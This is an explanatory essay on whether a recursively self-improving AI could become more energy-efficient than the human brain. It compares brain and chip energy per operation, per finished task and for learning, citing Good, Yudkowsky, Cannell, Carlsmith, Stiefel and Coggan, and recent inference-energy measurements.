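# Could an AI System Redesign Itself to Be Far More Efficient Than the Human Brain?

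## The claim and the different meanings of "more efficient"

Recursive self-improvement is a hypothetical process in which an AI system improves its own design, and the improved system then does the same. Most writing on the subject is about how intelligent such a system could become. A narrower claim is that the process would end in a machine that outthinks a person while using less power than a human brain. The brain sets a demanding standard. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, put its consumption at about 12 watts, compared with 150 watts for a typical laptop processor and 21 million watts for Frontier, the fastest supercomputer at the time.

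The claim has four steps. First, an AI running on a supercomputer becomes as capable as a good human AI researcher. Second, it uses that ability to find a better architecture, which is the design of a neural network's units, their connections and how information flows through them. Third, the new architecture lets it run on less computing power or do more on the same machine. Fourth, it is now a better researcher, so it finds further improvements, and the cycle repeats.

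The claim depends mostly on how long the improvements continue, because halving an AI's power use once is ordinary engineering. Frontier draws about 1.75 million times as much power as a brain. If the first AI of this kind needed a machine of that size (nobody knows whether it would), its power use would have to halve 21 times in a row, with no loss of ability, to get below 12 watts.

### Neurons, chips and joules

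A human brain contains about 10^11 neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. A pulse from one neuron acts on the next at a junction called a synapse, and a brain has roughly 10^14 of these. Synapses vary in strength, and much of learning consists of changes in that strength. Artificial neural networks loosely imitate this with simple units that pass numbers to one another. A number called a parameter, or weight, sets how strongly one unit affects another, and training adjusts these parameters. A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

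A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. At 12 watts, a brain uses about a million joules a day. A machine that draws more power than a brain can still use less energy if it finishes a task sooner. For example, a 150-watt processor that solves a problem in one second uses 150 joules, while a brain that takes a minute to solve it uses 720.

An ordinary computer stores the parameters in memory that is separate from the processor, so they have to travel to the processor before it can use them, and each trip uses energy. On a large GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, the distance is about 3 centimetres, according to the engineer Jacob Cannell in *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay on the physics of brains and computers. A synapse stores its strength where it applies it, so it avoids most of this traffic.

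### From Good to Yudkowsky

The idea of self-improving machines predates concern about their energy use. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess the principles of later ones.

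Good mentions energy only in passing in the paper. He remarks that cryogenic electronics, which work at very low temperatures, consume little power, which would be valuable in such a machine. He calls the brain "extremely efficient", given how unreliable its neurons are. But he also suspected that a computer built from reliable parts might need far fewer operations per second than a brain performs, which is an early form of the present claim. Good (1962) had suggested that a machine might improve itself by becoming larger, and in the 1965 paper it does so by acquiring new equipment. Neither describes a machine reducing its own power use.

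Half a century later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recast Good's argument as a question about returns on investment. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked how much further improvement each improvement leads to. He borrowed the letter k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006, yet the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky argued that the corresponding number for a capable AI would be well above one, because an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, which no human researcher can do.

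His main evidence was the fossil record of human ancestors, which he said shows no sign that each step up in intelligence took evolution much longer than the one before. He conceded that this is hard to quantify and presented the size of the returns as an open problem. The paper contains no measurement of k for any AI system.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) later gave a number for the brain, stating that it spends roughly half a million times as much energy on its computation as thermodynamics requires at body temperature. This is because, he said, neurons must pump thousands of ions back across their membranes before they can fire again. The number compares the brain with a physical minimum, not with a machine that anyone knows how to build. Cannell later distinguished two readings in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. Yudkowsky could mean that a machine as capable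 as the brain could run on about a millionth of the energy with no great sacrifice in size or speed, or only that the brain is far from the limit for exotic computers that exist in theory. Cannell thought Yudkowsky meant the first, stronger version and was wrong. The energy claim needs something like that version, because the weaker one could be true even if nobody ever built a better thinking machine that runs on 12 watts.

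### New software or new hardware

People often conflate two forms of the claim. In the software form, the AI rewrites its own programs and network but keeps running on the same chips. In the hardware form, it also designs new chips, which a factory has to make.

Cannell's later essay contains a formula that keeps the two apart. In simplified form:

capability = (capability per operation) × (operations per joule) × (joules available)

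Software affects the first factor, while the chip determines the second, the energy used per operation. A programmer can choose operations that use less energy, for instance by working with less precise numbers, but can't change how much energy a given chip uses for a given operation.

Code can cut the number of operations, sometimes enormously. Suppose a program has to find one name in an alphabetical list of a million. If it starts at the top and checks every entry, it may need a million comparisons. If it opens the list in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats, it needs about 20. The chip and the energy per comparison stay the same, so the energy spent on comparisons falls by a factor of up to 50,000, though a programmer can make this gain only once.

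Yudkowsky expected the software form to come first. In his 2013 scenario, large gains come "without setting up new chip factories". He argued that an AI able to improve by 0.1 percent every hour, reinvesting each gain, would prefer this to a project that returned 100-fold after twelve months, because the hourly gains would compound to about 6,300-fold in a year. The arithmetic is right as long as the hourly gains continue, but Yudkowsky accepted that changes to the code would eventually reach a limit.

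Cannell thinks the ceiling on software gains is close. His example is video games, where programmers soon learned to get nearly all the available performance out of each new generation of machines. He argues that no engineer, however brilliant, will get a modern game engine to run on a 1970s Atari. Once software reaches that ceiling, only new hardware helps, and new GPUs take months or years to arrive. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a data page from a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more energy efficient each year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes nearly seven years.

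*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives one reason, based on speed, to think that a mind could run on fewer operations than a brain performs. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can do only a short sequence of steps in that time and compensates by doing a vast number in parallel. A processor can do a billion steps one after another in the same second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one that does the same total number of operations per second, but a slow parallel machine can't always imitate a fast serial one, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some tasks should therefore need far fewer operations on a chip. Cannell replies that modern chips get their power from working in parallel, and that a GPU used one step at a time would leave nearly all of its 100 billion transistors idle. The successful AI systems of recent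 years are also highly parallel. Yudkowsky's argument shows that some tasks need fewer operations when done serially, but it doesn't show whether general intelligence is one of them.

### Three measures of efficiency

**Operations per joule** measures the efficiency of hardware. Frontier performs 1.685 × 10^18 operations a second on 21 million watts, or about 80 billion per joule. The usual unit for the brain is the synaptic operation, one signal crossing one synapse. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 of these per second on 10 watts, or 10^13 per joule, about 125 times Frontier's figure. Frontier is a scientific machine, and chips built for AI do better. Stiefel and Coggan also warn that synaptic and arithmetic operations may not be comparable.

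**Joules per finished task** avoids that problem because it counts only the energy used and the result produced. A person who needs a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers uses about 720 joules of brain energy. A 150-watt laptop processor uses less than a millionth of a joule, even at a billion multiplications a second, which is slow for such a processor. At that rate the laptop does fewer than seven million multiplications per joule, so the brain is more than a million times better on the first measure. But it is billions of times worse on joules per finished task, because it has no circuit for long multiplication and has to use huge numbers of synaptic operations to imitate one.

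**Data or energy needed to learn** is what a system uses before it can do the task at all. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. Yudkowsky has cited it as proof of how quickly a machine can surpass human knowledge, since it needed about a day. Cannell points out that it used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any human expert could in a lifetime, so it showed no advantage over people in how much it learned from each game. Both descriptions are fair, because AlphaZero learned faster than people and played better, but needed more data. As for energy, a brain running at 12 watts for 32 years uses about 1.2 × 10^10 joules, which Frontier uses in under ten minutes.

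A system can become more efficient on every one of these measures and still use more energy in total. In a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, a mutation lets the brain, which uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, do the same work on 19 percent. If extra thinking were of little use, brains would then evolve to be smaller. The brains of human ancestors grew instead, because better algorithms made each additional bit of brain more useful. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and AI is following the same pattern. Epoch AI finds that demand for computing has outpaced the gains in efficiency, and that as of 2025 the power needed to train the leading models was doubling every year. An AI that redesigned itself might well choose to do more on the same machine, in which case its power use would never come near 12 watts.

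### Three answers

Stiefel and Coggan conclude from an equation based on detailed brain simulations that the energy gap between brains and present-day chips makes an artificial superintelligence highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is already near the practical limits for ordinary computers, so an AI that matched it would have little room left to improve. Yudkowsky holds that the room for improvement is very large. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, also finds a good deal of room. It estimates that present chip technology could still gain about 200-fold in operations per joule, and that more may be possible beyond it.

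These positions differ as much over software as over chips. Stiefel and Coggan assume that equal intelligence requires computation of equal complexity and refuse to count "shortcuts" through clever code, which rules out the software form of the claim from the start. They allow that hardware modelled more closely on biology might close the gap. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, the researcher Anders Sandberg answers an energy objection of this type by noting that few developers, if any, think AI must keep its current architectures. Cannell does not rule out better software, but thinks a sudden gain of many orders of magnitude unlikely, because evolution and human engineers searched separately and arrived at much the same solutions. Yudkowsky thinks the brain's algorithms are no closer to the best possible than its neurons are to the limits of physics.

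## Energy per operation in brains and chips

Estimates of how much more efficient today's chips would have to become to match the brain range from almost no improvement to a factor of 10^13. Differing figures for the brain's power use explain little of this disagreement. Most authors put it at about 20 watts, while *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives about 17 and Stiefel and Coggan use 12. Authors differ far more over what counts as an operation, and over whether a computer has to reproduce what neurons do or only get the same results.

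### What the brain spends its power on

Nearly all of the brain's energy comes from glucose, which cells convert into ATP, the molecule that powers most of their internal work. Much of that work is pumping ions across cell membranes. A resting neuron keeps different concentrations of sodium and potassium ions inside and outside its membrane, which produces a voltage. When a signal arrives, channels in the membrane open, ions flow through and the voltage changes. Pumps then use ATP to move the ions back.

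Jamadar and colleagues give separate energy budgets for the brain's two kinds of tissue. Grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and synapses, uses about 70 percent of its energy for signalling. This includes 49 percent for transmission at synapses and 9 percent for electrical pulses, with the rest going to handling calcium and recycling the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Another 20 percent maintains the resting voltage, and about 11 percent goes to general upkeep of the cells. White matter, which consists mainly of the long fibres that connect distant regions, uses 82 percent of its energy for resting voltage and upkeep and 18 percent for signalling.

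*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) divided the energy budget differently. It counted a neuron as computing when it combines the inputs at its synapses, and as communicating when it sends a pulse along its fibre and releases chemicals at the far end. It found that computation in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, takes only 0.1 watts, while communication takes 3.5 watts. These figures are sensitive to how the energy is counted. A year earlier, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at a little over 20 times as much.

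Chips, like brains, spend most of their energy on moving information, so comparing the tenth of a watt used for the brain's computation with a chip's total power would exaggerate the brain's advantage. According to figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules), while fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much. A fair comparison has to leave out the same kinds of energy use on both sides. Stiefel and Coggan, for example, suggest subtracting the energy used to maintain the brain's tissue, but they make no similar deduction for the computer.

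Hard thinking barely changes the brain's total energy use. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed studies that used brain scans to track glucose consumption and blood flow, and concluded that a demanding task raises energy use by about 5 percent over rest, or less than one watt. The other 95 percent goes to upkeep and to activity with no direct link to the task, such as consolidating memories.

Some of the brain's background activity seems to keep it ready to think, so we can't conclude that thinking uses less than a watt. Jamadar and colleagues cite evidence that a much quieter brain would be slow to start on a new task. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* quotes the neuroscientist Jordan Theriault, who believes that the brain uses most of its energy to manage the body and find its way through a complicated environment. A computer without a body could skip some of that work,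 but researchers don't know exactly how the brain's background energy use divides among its functions, so nobody can say how much energy this would save.

### How researchers estimate the brain's computation

Researchers have to infer the brain's computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second, because no instrument measures it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares four ways of estimating it and draws on conversations with more than 30 experts.

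Carlsmith relies most on a method that starts from the number of signals that cross synapses. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he assumes that a pulse reaches each one between 0.1 and 1 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. In the simplest model, each signal requires one FLOP, which adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith's full range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper end allows about 100 FLOPs per signal, to cover learning, the process that determines whether the neuron fires, and anything else the simple model omits.

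Several older estimates used rates of 10 or even 100 pulses per second, which would greatly raise the total. Carlsmith thinks these rates are too high, partly because the brain couldn't supply the energy for them. He cites a calculation by neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 pulses per second in each neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Quanta Magazine gives a higher average of 4, but also reports that only about a fifth of the pulses arriving at a synapse cause it to release any chemical. That leaves 0.8 successful signals per second, which is within Carlsmith's range. The brain apparently fires slowly to save energy. A neuron would transmit the most information at about 250 pulses per second, but the most per unit of energy at under 10.

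Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from artificial networks that perform some of the same tasks. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guesses that a network as good as a person would need 100 times more, and that classifying pictures accounts for 1 percent of what the visual cortex does. The visual cortex has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He describes the guesses as "very made-up", and the result is useful mainly because it is consistent with the estimate from counting synaptic signals.

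The other two methods are less informative. One uses the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, to calculate that an ideal computer could perform about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on 20 watts. The other uses the brain's capacity to send information between its parts and gives estimates of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith did not check. Overall, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain with the right software, and he sees less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

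Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to match the brain, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares himself to someone who wants to build a bridge out of bricks and has only one existing bridge to study. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If the bridge is made of steel, no single number of bricks is "equivalent" to it. The brain is more like the steel bridge, since it doesn't perform floating-point operations.

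A synaptic operation can involve less or more computation than one FLOP. A pulse either arrives or doesn't, so a synapse has nothing to multiply, whereas an artificial network usually multiplies and then adds, which counts as two FLOP. Synapses are also imprecise. One study found that their strengths carry about 4.7 bits of information, enough to distinguish 26 levels, while a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough. On the other hand, the effect of a signal rises and fades over many milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this alone. Synapses also change their strength as they work, which a simple count of signals leaves out.

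Estimates of the brain's efficiency can differ greatly depending on what counts as an operation. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) estimate that the brain performs 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 60 times the top of Carlsmith's range, and conclude that it reaches 79 percent of the efficiency that the Landauer limit allows. Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation achieves 10^8 times fewer bits per joule than the best possible. Ma and Guo's number carries little weight here because it comes from their own model of how neurons group together and is far from most other estimates.

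### Operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, counts one operation per synaptic signal and divides by the brain's power:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.7 signals per second) ÷ (20 watts) = 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 operations per joule

The result is 3.5 to 35 trillion, a range that includes Cannell's estimate of 10 trillion. The tenfold spread comes entirely from uncertainty about the number of synapses.

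Olin-Ammentorp compared this with a survey of 170 AI chips. Most fell below even 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers came close to that level or passed it. Multiplying shorter numbers takes less energy because the circuits are smaller and switch fewer transistors. He expects the gap to shrink further and perhaps close within a decade.

The newest chips already reach that level, according to published specifications. NVIDIA gives figures for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which entered full production in 2026. Dividing the site's peak speed by its power gives the efficiency of the whole installation. The last column halves that result because the nearest counterpart of a synaptic operation is a multiplication and an addition, which count as two operations in the peak speed.

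| Number format | Peak speed of the site (FLOP/s) | FLOP per joule | Multiply-and-add pairs per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, counting skipped zeros | 2 × 10^21 | 20 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^21 | 14 trillion | 7 trillion |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10^20 | 7 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^20 | 1.6 trillion | 0.8 trillion |

The top row overstates the chip's efficiency because it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Without them, a Rubin site using 8-bit numbers matches the low estimate for the brain, and one using 4-bit numbers doubles it. This is still only a fifth of the high estimate. Scientific supercomputers, which need 64-bit numbers, are much less efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives 59 billion operations per joule for El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

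Chips rarely reach these peak rates because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Sharma takes one trillion FLOP per joule as a realistic figure for AI work in 2026, though this is a round number rather than a measurement. If it is about right, the brain is 7 to 70 times more efficient per operation. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives a much lower efficiency for a complete system, which it estimates uses 10 to 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. That is only 10 to 100 billion operations per joule. Its estimate for the circuits alone is 0.1 to 5 picojoules for a multiplication and addition.

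NVIDIA's specifications suggest why the two estimates are so far apart. A Rubin chip can read 19.2 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, or about 38 trillion 4-bit parameters. If it uses each parameter only once per read, it can perform at most 38 trillion multiply-and-add pairs per second. Each chip's share of the site's power is 2,500 watts, so this comes to 15 billion pairs per joule, or 65 picojoules per pair. A chip working this way would be hundreds to thousands of times less efficient than the brain. Data centres avoid this by batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that each parameter read from memory is used for all of them.

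Ordinary computers separate memory from processing, and the brain does not. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) makes this separation a central part of its argument that AI is inefficient compared with a 20-watt brain. The argument is strong for a machine that serves one person, but much weaker for a busy data centre.

Ordinary engineering could close a gap of 7 to 70 times without help from a self-improving AI. If the efficiency of AI hardware keeps improving by 40 percent a year, the rate that Epoch AI reports, this will take about 6 to 13 years.

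### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Stiefel and Coggan arrive at a far larger gap because they start from a simulation of brain tissue. Their equation for the power that an artificial superintelligence would need is:

E = (power of one brain) × f × G × s

Here f is how many times less efficient a computer is than a brain, G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. The value of s is set at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

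Stiefel and Coggan take f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in cellular and molecular detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so they multiply the power by 10,000 and get 2.7 gigawatts. They state that this makes the brain 9 × 10^8 times more efficient. The simulation also needed more than eight hours for one second of brain activity, which is about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so they multiply by 30,000 and get 2.7 × 10^13 for f.

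The equation gives 12 × (2.7 × 10^13) × 1 × 3, or 9.7 × 10^14 watts, for a machine that has to surpass a single brain, and 7.8 × 10^24 watts for one that has to surpass all eight billion people together. The United States had 1.2 × 10^12 watts of generating capacity in 2022, so even the smaller result is about 800 times that.

This calculation divides 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and gets 9 × 10^8, but the correct result is 2.25 × 10^8. That makes f about 6.8 × 10^12 and reduces both results to a quarter of what the paper states. The correction hardly affects the conclusion, since the single-brain machine would still need 200 times the capacity of the United States.

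The choice of computer makes a bigger difference. The Blue Brain simulation used about 1,460 trillion FLOP/s on 270 kilowatts, or 5.4 billion FLOP per joule. Frontier is about 15 times more efficient. If the simulation ran equally well on Frontier, the power requirement would drop by another factor of 15, but it would still be more than ten times the generating capacity of the United States. The simulation might not run equally well, because simulations of this kind also depend heavily on memory.

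### Simulating a neuron and doing its job

A more serious problem is that the equation measures the energy needed to imitate a brain rather than the energy needed to think. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes vastly more computation than adding two numbers, so the simulation would be a poor guide to how much energy addition requires. The same method gives the opposite answer if a person imitates a computer by doing long multiplication, since it would rate the brain billions of times less efficient than a laptop.

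The computing power a brain simulation needs depends mostly on how much detail it includes. Carlsmith cites estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that range from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of how groups of neurons behave, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for one that tracks individual molecules. Existing simulations also differ widely. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a simulation of 15 billion simple neurons on 1,000 GPUs, while Blue Brain used 720 processors for 10 million detailed ones. The comparison is rough, since the simple neurons had only 100 incoming synapses each and real ones have thousands. Neither project was looking for the most efficient way to do what a brain does.

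In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg argues that the energy use of an AI built from scratch might be almost unrelated to these energy requirements. Such an AI could work directly with higher-level representations, such as words or objects, instead of the billions of neural firings that produce them in a brain. The energy needed to emulate a brain would then be a poor guide to the energy needed for intelligence.

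Stiefel and Coggan partly accept this. They allow that a version of the brain without precise biological detail might be 1,000 times more efficient, but say that this would only reduce the problem. For a machine that has to surpass one brain, it removes most of the problem. With the arithmetic corrected, the requirement falls to 240 gigawatts, a fifth of the generating capacity of the United States. On hardware as efficient as Frontier, it would be about 16 gigawatts. That is still an enormous amount of power, but it is physically possible to supply, and it contradicts their claim that any reasonable assumptions leave the total orders of magnitude above what a large industrial nation uses.

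Replacing the simulation with Carlsmith's estimates changes the result far more. At Sharma's one trillion FLOP per joule, 10^15 FLOP/s takes 1,000 watts. Stiefel and Coggan's factor of three raises this to 3,000 watts, compared with the 9.7 × 10^14 watts in their paper. Before that factor is applied, even 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is very probably more than enough, would take one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station. Stiefel and Coggan's larger scenario, matching eight billion people at once, holds up better. At 3,000 watts each, it would take 2.4 × 10^13 watts, slightly more than humanity's total power use today. But a machine can be more efficient than a brain without replacing everyone's thinking at once.

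An AI that started at 1,000 watts would need to halve its power use six or seven times to get below 12 watts, compared with 21 times if it started on a machine like Frontier. If matching the brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the AI would start at 100 kilowatts and need about 13 halvings. If it takes only 10^13 FLOP/s, the machine would already use just 10 watts.

Stiefel and Coggan's main reply is that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's structure but must carry out the same amount of computation. They compare this to a car and an ox, which operate differently but do the same physical work when they pull a cart a given distance. The analogy fails because physics fixes the work needed to pull a cart, while the number of operations needed to solve a problem depends on the method. For example, searching an alphabetical list by repeatedly halving it usually takes fewer steps than reading it from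 the top. They also assume their conclusion by defining equal intelligence in a way that excludes a machine that uses a thousandth of the computation to do everything a person can do.

Stiefel and Coggan do make one testable claim, that networks of highly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice". Language models consist of units at least that simple, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that they match or exceed people at some tasks. By late 2026, they could also solve open problems in mathematics and finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2023, Stiefel and Coggan could reasonably dismiss success at producing text as success in a limited domain, but that is hard to maintain now that the domain includes original research. A machine evidently doesn't need to reproduce the complexity inside a neuron to do some of the most demanding intellectual work that people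 do.

Their case is stronger for agency and adaptation, which their definition of intelligence also requires. People keep learning from experience as they act, while Olin-Ammentorp points out that AI systems still separate training from use. Continuous learning might need more complicated units, or many more operations per signal. But Carlsmith's upper figure of 10^17 FLOP/s already includes an allowance for learning, and it is less than a millionth of the 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s that the Blue Brain simulation would need to run a human brain in real time.

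## Energy per finished piece of work and for learning

Comparing the joules that a chip and a human brain need for the same piece of work, such as a word, the answer to a maths problem or a day of programming, is more useful than comparing the power they draw. A processor such as NVIDIA's H100 draws hundreds of watts, tens of times more than the brain's 20 or so. But a chip in a data centre can write for hundreds of people at once, while a brain can hold only one conversation, so the difference in power is a misleading measure of efficiency.

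### Joules per word

Olin-Ammentorp makes the comparison for speech. People in conversation typically speak about 200 words a minute, so at 20 watts:

(20 joules per second × 60 seconds) ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

Speaking rates mostly fall between 100 and 300 words a minute, which gives a range of 4 to 12 joules per word. He compared this with published measurements for 12 language models on NVIDIA chips, counting two tokens per word, and found that the models used distinctly less energy per word than people.

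The result depends on which energy is counted for the brain and for the models. Olin-Ammentorp includes the energy a brain uses to see, hear and run the body during speech, because a brain can't switch these functions off. If only the extra power for concentrated thought counted, which is less than one watt according to Jamadar and colleagues, a spoken word would take at most 0.3 joules. The measurements for the models cover only the GPUs. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that Google's total energy for serving its models is about 1.7 times what the active chips use.

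The models also owe their low figures to batching, which spreads the cost of fetching the weights over many requests. Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect with a simple formula for a batch of b requests:

energy per token = (m × b + k) ÷ b

Here k is the energy each step uses regardless of the number of requests, mainly to fetch the weights, and m is the extra energy each request adds. The formula simplifies to m + k ÷ b, so a larger batch reduces the fixed energy per token, but the total energy per token can't fall below m.

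*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that can be used to estimate m and k in the formula. Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, used 0.209 joules per token in ordinary conversation with 128 requests in a batch, and 0.151 joules with 512. Both figures fit if m is 0.13 joules and k is 9.9 joules. The other rows of the table follow from the formula.

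| Requests in the batch | Joules per token | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 20 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 128 (measured) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 512 (measured) | 0.15 | 0.30 |

When the model handles 512 requests at once, it uses a twentieth of the energy per word that a person does. When it handles one, it uses more than three times as much as a person. The single-request figure is a long extrapolation from two measurements and may well be too high. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates which ignore batching and other standard techniques are 4 to 20 times too high. Multiplying the 512-request figure of 0.151 joules per token by 20 gives about 3 joules per token, or 6 per word, which is about the same as human speech.

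A self-improving AI that is meant to run on 12 watts can't spread the energy used to read its weights across a batch if it follows a single train of thought. It could run hundreds of copies of itself in one batch, and each copy would then use little energy, but together they would draw the full power of the chip.

A smaller model on low-power hardware can avoid much of the penalty. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) tested AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps, on a device that drew 25 to 34 watts in one set of tests. One agent built a working simulation of a power converter in 80 minutes and generated 102,000 tokens. At that power, it used 1.2 to 1.6 joules per token, or about 3 joules per word. AI can therefore already do some useful engineering work on little more power than a brain uses, though that is far from everything a brain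 can do.

### From a single prompt to a day's work

One watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules, enough to run a brain for three minutes at 20 watts or a whole body for 36 seconds at 100 watts.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, gives 0.34 Wh for a short chatbot answer, including the server and cooling. Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. Five independent estimates for standard chat systems agree to within a factor of 1.8, so these figures are fairly reliable.

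They also weaken Olin-Ammentorp's result. A short answer in Bahi's database has 250 to 500 tokens, or 125 to 250 words at two tokens per word. At 0.34 Wh per answer, that is 5 to 10 joules per word, about the same as human speech. Even with batching, the large commercial models seem to have no clear advantage per word when the whole data centre's energy use is included.

Reasoning models use far more energy because they write out long chains of thought before they answer. Chung and colleagues found that models solving problems this way wrote about ten times as many tokens as in conversation and used 25 times the energy, 4,625 joules per response instead of 184. Energy rises faster than the number of tokens because long responses take up more memory, so fewer fit in a batch. For Qwen 3 32B, the largest batch fell from 512 responses to 128, and the energy per token doubled to 0.312 joules.

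At that rate, the model can generate 19 tokens with six joules, about the energy a person uses to say one word. If it generates more than 19 tokens, including hidden ones, for each word of its final answer, it uses more energy per word than a person speaking. Qwen's average reasoning response used 2,192 joules, enough for a person to say 365 words, though the final answer to a maths problem may be a single number.

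However, people also think before they answer, so comparing the energy used per solved problem is fairer. The AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. A contestant's brain uses 4 Wh in that time. Yang and Armour measured 86 open models and found that those scoring above 80 percent on the AIME used between 1.5 and 50 Wh of GPU energy per correct answer. The most efficient used less than half the energy of a contestant who solves every problem, and the least efficient used about 12 times as much. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports an even higher 87 Wh per problem for a complete system, which used nearly 30 joules per token.

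These differences depend as much on the model as on the chip. Yang and Armour compared two models with similar scores on the same hardware and found that one used 27 times as much energy as the other. Turning on reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average, but the improvement in score varied widely between model families.

Agents use the most energy because they reread their earlier work at every step. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the median request contained 68,000 tokens of input and produced 247 tokens of output. The system had already processed about 93 percent of the input and could reuse the stored results, which takes some energy but much less than processing the input again.

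Nobody outside the AI companies can directly measure the energy the leading agents use. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, multiplied the tokens in his own logs by an estimated energy per token and got 41 Wh for his median session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather did the same for his heavier use and got about 600 Wh per session and 3,000 Wh per day. Both assumed that rereading a stored token takes about a tenth of the energy of processing a new one, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the price. Hausfather's total could be about half or twice as large under other assumptions he tried.

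| Piece of work | Source | Energy (Wh) | Brain time at 20 W | Body time at 100 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | Bahi | 0.34 | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Long reasoning answer | Oviedo and colleagues | 3.9 | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Coding session, lighter user | Couch | 41 | 2 hours | 25 minutes |
| Engineering task on a local device | *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* | 79 | 4 hours | 47 minutes |
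| Coding session, heavy user | The Climate Brink | 600 | 30 hours | 6 hours |
| Full day of coding agents, heavy user | The Climate Brink | 3,000 | 150 hours | 30 hours |

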